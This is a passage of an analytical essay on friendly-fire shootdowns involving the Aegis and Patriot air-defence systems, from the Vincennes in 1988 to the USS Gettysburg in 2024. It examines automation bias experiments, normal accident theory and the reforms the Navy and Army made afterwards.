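However, a person authorised the shot at the Tornado, and people controlled every step on the Vincennes. Kahn and colleagues at Georgetown conclude that having a human in the loop "cannot prevent all accidents or errors".

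People are also poor at catching a machine's mistakes. Cummings cites a 1999 experiment in which the psychologist Linda Skitka and colleagues had people watch gauges while doing a tracking task. Of 40 participants, 39 followed wrong directions from an automated aid, although they could have checked the directions against other evidence that contradicted them.

Hawley calls the result the "dangerous middle ground" of automation, where the machine is too unreliable to leave alone but the person watching it cannot be relied on to step in at the right moment.

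American policy does not settle the question. Pentagon officials and others often cite a rule requiring a human in the loop, but no such rule exists, as Horowitz (2025) points out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*.

William Kennedy, who served on nuclear missile submarines and later worked on reactor safety, suggested a compromise to Scharre. Machines may be more reliable in emergencies their designers foresaw, and people are needed for the rest. On this view, Patriot should handle a mass missile attack, and people should deal with a friendly aircraft that looks like a missile. But a crew must first know which of these it is facing. The crews of 2003 thought they were under missile attack, the emergency Patriot's designers had planned for.

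### Do organisation and training matter more?

The Georgetown report compares the Army and the Navy because their systems have similar capabilities. Patriot and Aegis can both label tracks, pick out threats and fire without a person's approval. But the Army's guidance in 2002 made automatic engagement the default for Patriot, while the Navy had several sailors help identify each track and warned them that parts of Aegis could fail. The report describes the Army's approach as a bias towards the system and the Navy's as a bias towards the human.

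The comparison is useful because an organisation can change its training and rules without waiting for new software. The British board's findings on the Tornado support this comparison. Soldiers who had practised rejecting false alarms might have questioned the missile symbol.

But one service tended to trust the machine and the other tended to trust people, and both shot down the wrong aircraft. An organisational explanation that accepts opposite habits as causes of the same kind of failure could account for almost any outcome.

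The evidence about the Navy is also weak for this purpose. The training manual that the report quotes dates from 1991, three years after the shootdown, so it doesn't show what the Vincennes crew had learned. The manual also isn't very cautious, since its advice to a crew with little time and no correct IFF reply is to "assume that the contact is an enemy", which is close to the assumption that put Flight 655 in danger.

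There is better evidence that accountability helps. Cummings cites a 2000 study by Skitka and two colleagues, who told some participants in a flight simulation that they would have to justify their performance. Those participants made fewer automation bias errors.

Cummings also suggests involving as few people as possible in each decision, because people feel less responsible in a group. That reasoning fits the Vincennes, where many people heard reports that the aircraft was descending and nobody checked them. It fits the Patriot crews less well, since only two people sat at the consoles.

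Her best-known idea, the "moral buffer", does not explain much here. She argues that a screen distances people from the harm they do and makes it easier to kill. But the Patriot crews thought they were shooting at unmanned missiles, and Rogers thought he was protecting his own crew.

### Normal accidents

If Perrow is right that some systems are bound to have accidents, better organisation cannot prevent them all. His theory of normal accidents concerns systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. Complexity means that the parts can affect one another in ways that operators and even designers do not foresee. Tight coupling means that a failure in one part spreads to others so quickly that people have little chance to step in.

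Scharre illustrates this with the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Moisture from a leaking seal shut off the pumps that cooled the reactor. Emergency pumps started, but no water got through because someone had left a valve closed. The operators did not notice because a repair tag for another system covered the warning light. The initial failures took 13 seconds, and the operators needed eight minutes to find the closed valve.

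The launch that killed White looks much like this. Leaving the batteries in automatic mode and putting the launchers on standby each made sense, but together they meant that an order to get ready caused a launch.

According to Ding, the theory also includes a conflict over who should be in charge. Tightly coupled systems need central authority because small faults spread fast, but complex systems need decisions made by people on the spot who understand them. In White's case, the battalion gave the order, but the setting that made it dangerous was at the battery.

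The theory only partly fits the Vincennes shootdown. Two conditions that were harmless separately, a range gate that stayed near the airfield and unusual atmospheric conditions over the Gulf, probably combined to produce the false F-14 identification. But the system was not very tightly coupled after that, because the crew had more than three minutes in which someone could have read the altitude or followed up on the officer's suggestion that the aircraft might be commercial.

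Scharre calls the Patriot shootdowns inevitable. He means that the particular chains of events were unlikely but some accident was probable, given how much the Army used the system. That is reasonable, but "inevitable" is too strong. The theory doesn't specify an accident rate, so one or five shootdowns would fit it as well as the two that occurred.

Other researchers are more hopeful. They study what they call high-reliability organisations, such as aircraft carrier decks, nuclear submarines and air traffic control centres, which run dangerous, complicated systems with few accidents. Hawley attributes their success to "intelligent wariness", a habit of looking for small errors before they grow. In 2017 he wrote that Patriot units were still not high-reliability organisations. He also thought they would find it hard to change, because some high-reliability organisations had to build cultures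 that put them at odds with the rest of their service.

### Experiments on identifying aircraft

Experiments can show how often people follow a machine's wrong advice, which accidents cannot. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, on a task much like the crews'. Each person had to decide from pictures whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy.

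After five practice rounds with feedback, each participant judged ten partly hidden aircraft, with 10 or 7 seconds for each. In most rounds, an adviser then gave an opinion, and the participant could keep or change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was a human analyst or an AI, whether it had been extensively tested or was still in training, and whether it was right.

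Participants changed their answers 23% of the time after receiving advice. When the adviser was an AI, the rate was about 20% for those with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those with a little more, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in the technology. The fall is less certain than the rise because few people scored that high. Only 25 of the 9,000 participants answered both questions about AI correctly.

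People also changed their answers more in the harder rounds, by about 3.4 percentage points. Time pressure may not explain the increase, because the harder rounds could also hide more of the aircraft, and it is sensible to rely on advice about something one can't see.

A bigger problem is that most participants were bad at the task. They averaged 2.65 correct answers in five practice rounds, barely better than guessing. Someone who is guessing loses little by following an adviser, so changing an answer is weak evidence of bias.

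Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university. For the main comparison, they used only the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough to work out the right answer.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
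| Changed to a wrong answer on the AI's advice, share of trials | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Estimated chance of following the AI when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Changed answer when the adviser was well tested | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Changed answer when the adviser was still in training | 4.6% | 11.4% |

The cadets were less than half as likely to follow wrong advice. They also paid attention to how well tested the adviser was, which the public hardly did. A Patriot crew that knew the Army's test results might therefore have been more careful.

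The study doesn't show that military training made the difference. The cadets were better at the task and knew more about AI, and they took part three years after the public, when AI was much more familiar. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores and AI background, but they don't claim to have found its cause.

They also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, and conclude that people distrust good advice far more often than they accept bad advice. The 45% rejection rate is probably too high. The study describes these as trials in which the AI disagreed with the participant's first answer, and gives 1,592 of them for the public. But the public judged 7,020 aircraft and had AI advice on 45% of them, half in the easier rounds. That makes about 1,580 easier trials with AI advice, so the study's count seems to include nearly all of them.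 If so, someone who gave the right answer and kept it when the AI agreed would count as having rejected the advice.

Neither experiment closely matches conditions in a Patriot shelter. Participants gave their own answer before hearing the adviser's, and people may defend an answer once they have given it. The crew that shot at the Tornado saw the computer's answer first. The experiments also tested only whether people act on bad advice, whereas the danger in automatic mode is that people fail to stop a machine that is about to act by itself.

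The advisers were right or wrong at random, so they had no record that could build trust either. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people make more automation bias errors when an aid is constantly accurate than when its accuracy varies. The Patriot crews had heard for years how well their system worked, so these experiments may understate how readily the crews would believe it.

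### What two failures cannot establish

People study the Vincennes and Patriot shootdowns because they went wrong, which makes them a poor guide to what causes such failures. Suppose crews are overloaded in 90% of tense encounters (an invented figure) and overload has no effect on their mistakes. Two accidents picked at random would still both involve overload 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9), and a reader who knew only those two would probably blame overload.

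To find out whether overload is dangerous, we would need to study cases that ended well. We would learn more about overload by finding out how busy American crews were during the 150 challenges they made in the month before the Vincennes fired than by studying another accident.

*Meaning-less Human Control* compares the two cases with the shootdowns of airliners over Ukraine in 2014 and Iran in 2020. More failures can reveal a pattern, but they cannot show how often the same conditions end safely. Ding includes a success, the software that American forces used during the 2021 airlift from Kabul and that its developers kept revising, but one success is not enough to estimate a rate. Studies of high-reliability organisations have the opposite weakness if researchers choose the organisations for their good records, since less safe organisations may have been just as wary.

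The Vincennes and Patriot cases differ in too many ways for anyone to isolate the effect of automation. They involved different services, weapons, enemies and kinds of target, and happened 15 years apart.

Two cases can still disprove a general rule. Keeping people in charge is not always safe, because the Vincennes crew erred even though the machine's measurements were right. Nor is it always enough to require human approval, since in the Tornado shootdown a person approved the machine's mistake.

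Comparisons within each case are more informative because fewer things differ. Of the two captains who believed the aircraft was an F-14, only Rogers was in a gun battle, and only he fired at it. That fits the overload explanation, but the aircraft was also flying toward his ship and not toward Carlson's. Of the two Patriot crews that saw a false missile on 2 April 2003, the one with more time held its fire. That suggests time was important, though the two crews were also dealing with different aircraft.

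## What did the Navy and the Army change, and did it work?

After the Vincennes shootdown, the Navy funded research into how crews make decisions under stress and what displays and training might help them. In 2003, Patriot crews first lost permission to fire and only later got new software and different training. After these changes, Patriot crews repeated some of the 2003 mistakes in Army tests, and in December 2024 an Aegis cruiser, USS Gettysburg, shot down an American fighter.

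### TADMUS

In 1990 the Navy began a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS). A Navy laboratory in San Diego worked on displays, and another in Orlando worked on training. Both concentrated on situations like the one Rogers had faced, in which a crew close to a coast has very little time to decide how to respond to an aircraft it cannot identify.

The San Diego researchers found that experienced officers seldom work through a list of options. They usually match what they see to a familiar pattern, and when nothing matches, they construct a story that would explain the evidence. Either way, an officer can keep believing a wrong answer if the evidence against it isn't visible.

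The researchers therefore built a display called the decision support system, to go beside the usual map of tracks. One window plotted an aircraft's altitude against its range and kept its earlier positions on the screen, so a climb appeared as a rising line. Operators on the Vincennes had to remember one altitude reading and compare it with the next. Another window listed the evidence for and against each explanation of a track. This list could have kept showing Rogers the civil code and the lack of radar emissions after an operator had labelled the airliner an F-14.

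Experienced officers then played the captain and the tactical action officer in simulated encounters, with and without the display. With it, they took defensive action in time against more of the threats and asked fewer questions to understand the situation. They were not in real danger, so the result is weaker evidence about how a frightened or tired crew would use the display.

Researchers in Orlando developed a way for crews to review their exercises. Crew members discussed how well they had shared information, how clearly they had spoken on the communication nets, whether they had backed one another up, and who had taken the lead. The Vincennes crew had trouble in most of these areas.

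The display would have helped more with the mistaken belief that the aircraft was descending than with its misidentification as an F-14. The misleading Mode II reply came from a panel whose range gate had stayed near the airfield, and showing the same reply in a new window would only have made it seem more reliable. A range gate that followed the selected aircraft would have been a simpler and better remedy.

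### The Air Force takes over Patriot's trigger

After Nathan White's death, the Air Force barred Patriot batteries from firing on their own authority, even in self-defence. According to Hawley, a battery could fire only when Air Force controllers specifically authorised it.

This rule would have applied to the Tornado shootdown, in which the Patriot crew fired in self-defence. The crew would have had to ask controllers before firing, and the controllers might have known that an aircraft was due back.

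But a ballistic missile often arrives before a battery can ask for permission and get an answer, so in Hawley's view the rule took Patriot "out of the fight". No Patriot fired again during the invasion, and luckily Iraq launched no more ballistic missiles that Patriot had to stop. The absence of further fratricides is therefore poor evidence that the rule was a good one. The rule prevented nearly all firing, and nobody found out how much damage that would have allowed in a missile attack.

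The change may also have taken time to reach every unit. Riggs's sources said Echo Battery still had authority to fire on its own the day after White died.

As of 2017, according to Hawley, the Air Force still had to approve any Patriot shot. This is close to the reverse of automatic mode, since someone outside the battery must now decide whether to fire.

### PDB-6 and a larger crew

The Army's main technical response was Post-Deployment Build 6 (PDB-6), a software update meant to fix many of the problems that had come up in the war. Hawley evaluated how well soldiers could use it during its operational test, and described the results in 2007.

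The test also covered a new way of organising the crew. The Army added a Fire Coordination Center, loosely modelled on the CIC of an Aegis cruiser, to the battalion command post. If it worked, the center would take over the decision to fire from the traditional pairing of battery shelter and battalion headquarters. Air defence officers had begun to accept that "two people inside a van" could no longer run engagements alone.

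A center with more people and a wider view of the sky might have helped the crew that shot down the Tornado, who had almost nothing to check their track against. But the crew of the Vincennes worked in a similar center and still shot down an airliner. Extra people can repeat an error to one another instead of catching it. Hawley wrote that the center had to improve the crew's understanding of the situation, and do so fast enough to stop ballistic missiles.

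Training for the test ran from autumn 2005 to summer 2006 and went badly. The soldiers completed the scheduled events but didn't reach the level of performance the events were supposed to produce. Hawley's team also thought the unit spent too little time on air battles, its standards were too low, and crews got poor feedback after exercises.

During the test, fratricides like those of 2003 were still "all-too-frequent", as were the conditions that lead to them. The system dropped tracks or matched them wrongly, and units lost their network connections.

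The new software may still have been better than the old despite these results. Because the crews were badly prepared, the Army could not separate the software's weaknesses from theirs, and Hawley warned that poor training would undermine any judgement on PDB-6 and the new center. He had argued since 1992 that the Army was preparing its operators badly, so this conclusion suited him. But the Army Evaluation Center reached a similar one, finding that PDB-6 demanded more of its operators than the Army's training standard provided. If so, an update meant to make Patriot safer could have made it too complicated for its crews.

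According to Hawley, the request to release PDB-6 for use mostly left out these problems. He attributed this partly to the Army classifying soldiers' performance in tests as a support matter, separate from the system's performance. A crew could therefore shoot down friendly aircraft in a test without the equipment appearing to have failed.

He also saw some progress. The Army's air defence school had begun trying out training that gave crews practice thinking through unfamiliar situations, and the Army was planning more updates and a new command system.

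### What had changed by 2017

Ten years later, Hawley thought the most important change was that the Army accepted that Patriot could be wrong. The Army had also added oversight to the decision to fire and included incidents like those of 2003 in its training. Instructors now taught soldiers how to question the system's classification of a track, the kind of check that Echo Battery's operators had no time to make in 2003.

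However, the Army had mostly added material to old courses without substantially lengthening the training, and it still moved soldiers off the consoles before they became fully proficient. A crew could therefore know to question a symbol but lack the experience to judge the answer.

Errors like those of 2003 still occurred when the Army tested new Patriot software. They were most common when a test went "off-script" and operators met situations they had not seen or trained for. This is worrying because a friendly aircraft that looks like a missile is almost by definition an unusual situation. Hawley gave no rate for these errors, so it is unclear from his account whether they had become rarer. His judgement also dates from January 2017 and cannot be used to rate today's software and crews.

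He was also sceptical of the formal safeguard, a requirement for "positive human control". Systems like Patriot had operated under it for roughly 20 years, but nobody had clearly defined the term. In his experience, officials considered the requirement met if there was "a warm body at the system's control station".

The American services also replaced Mode IV, the encrypted IFF reply that the Defense Science Board had found unreliable, with Mode 5, which uses newer encryption. A better code reduces the chance of a failed IFF exchange between an aircraft and a ship, but it doesn't help if the equipment at one end is broken and its operators don't know.

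### The Gettysburg arrives in the Red Sea

The Gettysburg is the same class of cruiser as the Vincennes. In December 2024 she was in the strike group of the aircraft carrier USS Harry S. Truman and coordinated the group's air and missile defence, much as the Vincennes had done for American ships in the Gulf. The group had come to fight the Houthis, an Iranian-backed movement in Yemen that was attacking ships with missiles and drones. The Truman entered the Red Sea on 14 December and the Gettysburg four days later.

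On the night of 21 to 22 December, the Gettysburg's crew mistook two of the Truman's F/A-18F Super Hornets for anti-ship cruise missiles and fired at them, destroying one and narrowly missing the other. All four airmen survived. A year later, the Navy published a heavily redacted investigation, along with a short summary in U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025).

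The cruiser Gettysburg had operated with the carrier strike group on only seven of the 45 days before it shot down a Navy F/A-18, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. A member of the group's staff told investigators that he would have liked a joint exercise "longer than two days". He complained that whenever something went wrong, the ships had to move on to the next item on the list instead of trying another way, Air Force Times reports.

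The crew also knew too little about that night's flying. Nobody from the carrier's air wing could remember a representative of the air and missile defence commander attending the strike rehearsal. According to Shukla's *Anatomy of a Fratricide*, the Gettysburg's crew had only a couple of printed slides from the briefing. The slides left out the plan for the defending fighters, the zones in which both fighters and missiles could engage, and the distances at which one was supposed to hand over to the other.

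Shukla, an Indian Air Force officer, puts much of the blame on how the group divided command. An officer on the carrier controlled the fighters, while the Gettysburg controlled missile defence. Each could act without asking unless a superior objected, an arrangement the Navy calls command by negation. Shukla thinks this works only when everyone has a clear picture of the battle and all the equipment is working. As in Patriot's automatic mode, a shot could go ahead if no superior objected, but on the Gettysburg a person still had to decide to fire.

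### Equipment that failed without the crew knowing

Three of the systems that should have identified the jets had known faults: IFF, Link 16, and Cooperative Engagement Capability (CEC). Link 16 is a radio network over which ships and aircraft share tracks and aircraft report their own position and identity. CEC combines sensor data from several ships and aircraft into one picture, according to DOT&E, the Pentagon's testing office.

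Because a helicopter was landing on the Gettysburg, the crew also had to reduce the coverage of the ship's main radar until shortly before the shots. The carrier's radar aircraft, an E-2D Hawkeye, was overhead, but its radar had problems too.

| System | What went wrong |
|---|---|
| IFF | An average of 11 Mode 5 failures a day in the week before, and five in the last five hours |
| Link 16 | Repeated losses, including one from about 1815Z until just after 2100Z |
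| CEC | IFF replies did not match up with its tracks |
| Ship's radar | Reduced coverage during the helicopter landing |
| E-2D Hawkeye | Trouble with its radar |

The Gettysburg's crew restarted the IFF after the failures that evening but did not report them to the strike group. The group's standing orders required every American ship to have fully working IFF, so the group's staff had no reason to think that the Gettysburg, the ship responsible for air defence, could not recognise their aircraft.

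The crew changed shifts while the jets were returning, according to The Washington Times (2025), and the new operators did not know about the IFF malfunction. Investigators described an "expectation and false belief" that both IFF and Link 16 were working.

This belief changed what a missing reply meant. As an invented example, suppose that ten friendly aircraft approach the ship for every enemy missile, and that a working IFF system misses one friendly reply in a hundred. There would then be one silent friendly aircraft for every ten missiles, so a silent track would be a missile 91% of the time. If the IFF is broken and misses every reply, there would be ten silent friendly aircraft for every missile, and the figure would fall to 9%. A silent track would look the same on the operators' screens in both cases.

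In the Tornado shootdown, the two airmen did not know that their IFF had failed. In the Gettysburg case, the fault was in the ship's IFF. The people deciding whether to fire were in a better position to discover it than the airmen had been, because the previous watch had been restarting the system all evening.

### The night of 21 December

The Truman's aircraft took off at about 1817Z to attack Houthi targets in Yemen, the strike group's first such mission. Minutes later, the Hawkeye's crew reported three possible cruise missiles 175 nautical miles away. By 2003Z, as the strike aircraft turned for home, the Hawkeye's crew was tracking eight more threats. The Houthis had responded sooner than the Gettysburg's crew expected, and commanders reassigned some of the returning jets to defend the ships. The Gettysburg's captain, Justin Hodges, told investigators that this surprised him, and he called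 his superiors to voice concern.

The strike group shot down two cruise missiles and two attack drones, and there were reports of more drones in the air, according to TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released (Updated)*. According to Shukla's timeline, the strike aircraft were back on the carrier by 2151Z. Some fighters, tankers and the Hawkeye were still flying, but people on the Gettysburg believed all friendly aircraft had landed.

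At 2323Z, the Gettysburg's crew detected two incoming tracks. The first was an F/A-18F that had been refuelling other jets. It was flying at 300 knots, had descended to about 2,000 feet and had already checked in with the carrier to land. The second was about five miles behind at 5,000 feet. On the cruiser, the tracks were labelled "unknown" instead of "friendly".

The anti-air warfare commander, the tactical action officer and the captain took part in the decision that followed. The captain decided to fire in self-defence, and at 2324Z someone on the Gettysburg announced by radio that the ship was engaging the first track "with birds", meaning missiles. About 40 seconds later, the crew went through the same steps and fired at the second jet.

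The first jet's crew saw the launch and assumed the missile was meant for a drone they had been looking for. It then turned towards them, and they ejected just before it hit. The second crew had seen the explosion, so they knew the next missile was meant for them. The pilot accelerated and manoeuvred to escape, with a hand on the ejection handle. The missile's motor burned out a few seconds before it passed one or two aircraft lengths behind them, close enough to shake the jet. The Gettysburg also tracked a third friendly aircraft but did not fire at it.

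A helicopter was approaching the Gettysburg's deck at the time, and nobody warned its crew. The flash of the first launch overwhelmed their night-vision goggles. The ship waved the helicopter off but fired the second missile while the aircraft was still nearby.

The strike group's staff were slow to understand what had happened. At 2325Z the group's legal officer noticed that a supposed missile was showing as a friendly track, and then a voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us." For almost five minutes, the officer in charge of the group's watch gave no order to cease fire.

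### Was the Gettysburg's crew overloaded?

The investigators mostly answered no. Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* quotes their finding that people on watch across the strike group "possessed sufficient information and the time required to prevent the incident". They also wrote that "multiple data points" should have shown the Gettysburg's crew that the aircraft were friendly.

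The timeline supports them on the amount of information. The heaviest part of the attack was over, the strike aircraft had landed, and few aircraft were left in the air. The crew had a simpler picture at 2323Z than two or three hours earlier, when they shot down no one by mistake.

The Gettysburg's crew had less time than the finding suggests, however. The finding covers people across the whole strike group, who had hours to report the IFF failures or ask which aircraft were still airborne, but the crew had less than two minutes between detecting the two tracks and announcing the first shot. The reduced radar coverage may have made the tracks harder to identify, because a track that first appears close to the ship looks more like a missile and gives the crew little history to examine.

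Investigators found that "physiological and psychological factors" may have made it harder for the people in the CIC to follow the situation. Business Insider reports that they considered fatigue a possible factor, and that there was some confusion over whether the attack had ended. Fatigue and uncertainty can do harm even without information overload, since a tired operator with only two tracks may fail to ask about either.

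Trust in the equipment explains more. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025) reports that investigators criticised people up and down the chain of command for relying too heavily on the accuracy of the ship's technology. Reviewers had found the same fault, automation bias, in the Patriot crews. This counts against the Georgetown researchers' view that the Army trusts its machines while the Navy trusts its people.

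### Why nobody stopped the captain

The investigators blamed Hodges most. They wrote that his decision to engage was "neither reasonable nor prudent", that he had a poor grasp of the situation, and that his team "was unable to help him regain it". The senior officers who reviewed the Vincennes shootdown had treated Rogers much more gently, although his crew killed 290 people.

They also blamed a lack of "forceful backup", the Navy's term for speaking up firmly when a colleague or superior seems to be making a mistake. It was missing in 1988 too, when Commander Carlson on USS Sides kept his doubts to himself because he assumed that Rogers knew more than he did. People in the Truman's strike group had good reason to assume the same of the Gettysburg, which was in charge of air defence.

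The investigators thought the admiral commanding the strike group should have stopped the second shot. That is a demanding standard, because he had perhaps 40 seconds after the first launch to learn that the target was friendly, realise that the Gettysburg was about to fire again and get an order to the ship. The five minutes without a cease-fire order are harder to excuse. Both missiles had already been launched, but the ship was tracking another friendly aircraft.

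The fleet commander, Vice Admiral George Wikoff, accepted some responsibility in writing, which no senior commander did for the 1988 shootdown. He wrote that he had failed to assess the combined risk of the group's faulty equipment and limited proficiency, and that assessing it would have encouraged people to ask more questions.

It is less clear whether the Navy punished Hodges. He left the ship about a month later, and TWZ and Air Force Times say the Navy relieved him. But the Washington Times describes his departure as the end of a standard two-year tour, and officers also use "relieved" for an ordinary handover. The Navy said it had held people accountable but would not say how.

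### Repairs after the Gettysburg

A Navy officer told reporters that the IFF fault was "not just a cruiser issue" and existed across the fleet. By December 2025, the Navy had spent more than $55 million correcting faults in the Aegis weapon system and had started 15 training initiatives. It had also set up an Office of Warfighting Advantage to incorporate lessons from accidents into future training.

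If the fault was that common, it cannot explain the shootdown by itself. More than 30 American surface warships had taken part in the fighting, and the Gettysburg case was the most serious friendly-fire incident of the Red Sea campaign. The Gettysburg probably differed from the other ships in combining a faulty IFF system with a new watch that did not know about the fault and a crew that had hardly worked with the aircraft it was protecting.

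The Navy's short public summary mentions only the lack of joint training, backup and cohesion. That is a fair list of what people did wrong, but it leaves out the equipment problems, including the ship's IFF failing several times a day.

It is still unknown whether the fixes have worked. Even the senior official who presented them said he could not be fully confident that the Navy had dealt with everything that might go wrong.

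### Losses in the Gulf in 2026

The war with Iran in 2026 has not yet provided a clear test of the reforms. On 2 March, three American F-15Es went down over Kuwait, and all six airmen survived. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) attributed the loss to "Kuwaiti air defenses", which suggests a missile battery on the ground. But people familiar with the case blamed at least one Kuwaiti F/A-18 fighter, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*. If they are right, neither Patriot nor Aegis shot the planes down. On 4 December, an American aircraft shot down an American F-16 near the Strait of Hormuz, according to Toropin's *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* (2026), so that loss did not involve ground or ship air defences either.

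### Which errors came back

The Gettysburg is therefore the best test so far, at least for the Navy.

| Error | Earlier case | On the Gettysburg |
|---|---|---|
| Treating a missing IFF reply as a sign of an enemy | Tornado | Came back |
| Not knowing that IFF had failed | Tornado's airmen | Came back, this time among those firing |
| Not knowing which harmless aircraft to expect | Vincennes, Tornado | Came back |
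| Doubts that did not reach or move the captain | Vincennes and Sides | Came back as a lack of forceful backup |
| Trusting the equipment too much | Tornado | Came back |
| Matching another aircraft's IFF reply to the target | Vincennes | No sign of it |
| Reporting a climb as a descent | Vincennes | No sign of it; the jets really were descending |
| A launch that nobody intended | Hornet, in Hawley's account | Did not happen; the captain decided to fire |

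The two mistakes most particular to the Vincennes, the stray IFF reply and the false descent, did not recur on the Gettysburg, but one night is weak evidence that the Navy's changes prevented them. The Gettysburg's crew were not misled by a reply from the wrong aircraft because their problem was a lack of replies. Both jets were descending to land, so a report of descent would have been correct.

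A display like the one from TADMUS would probably not have saved the first jet. Even if it had plotted the jet's descent perfectly, a crew expecting missiles might have found the line alarming. The list of evidence for and against would have been more useful, but only if it had included the IFF's unreliability.

The team training was closer to what the Gettysburg's crew needed. Since the 1990s, researchers had been teaching Navy crews to share information and back one another up, the skills that investigators found missing. These skills depend on people knowing each other's work well enough to notice when something is wrong, but the Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier whose aircraft it shot at.
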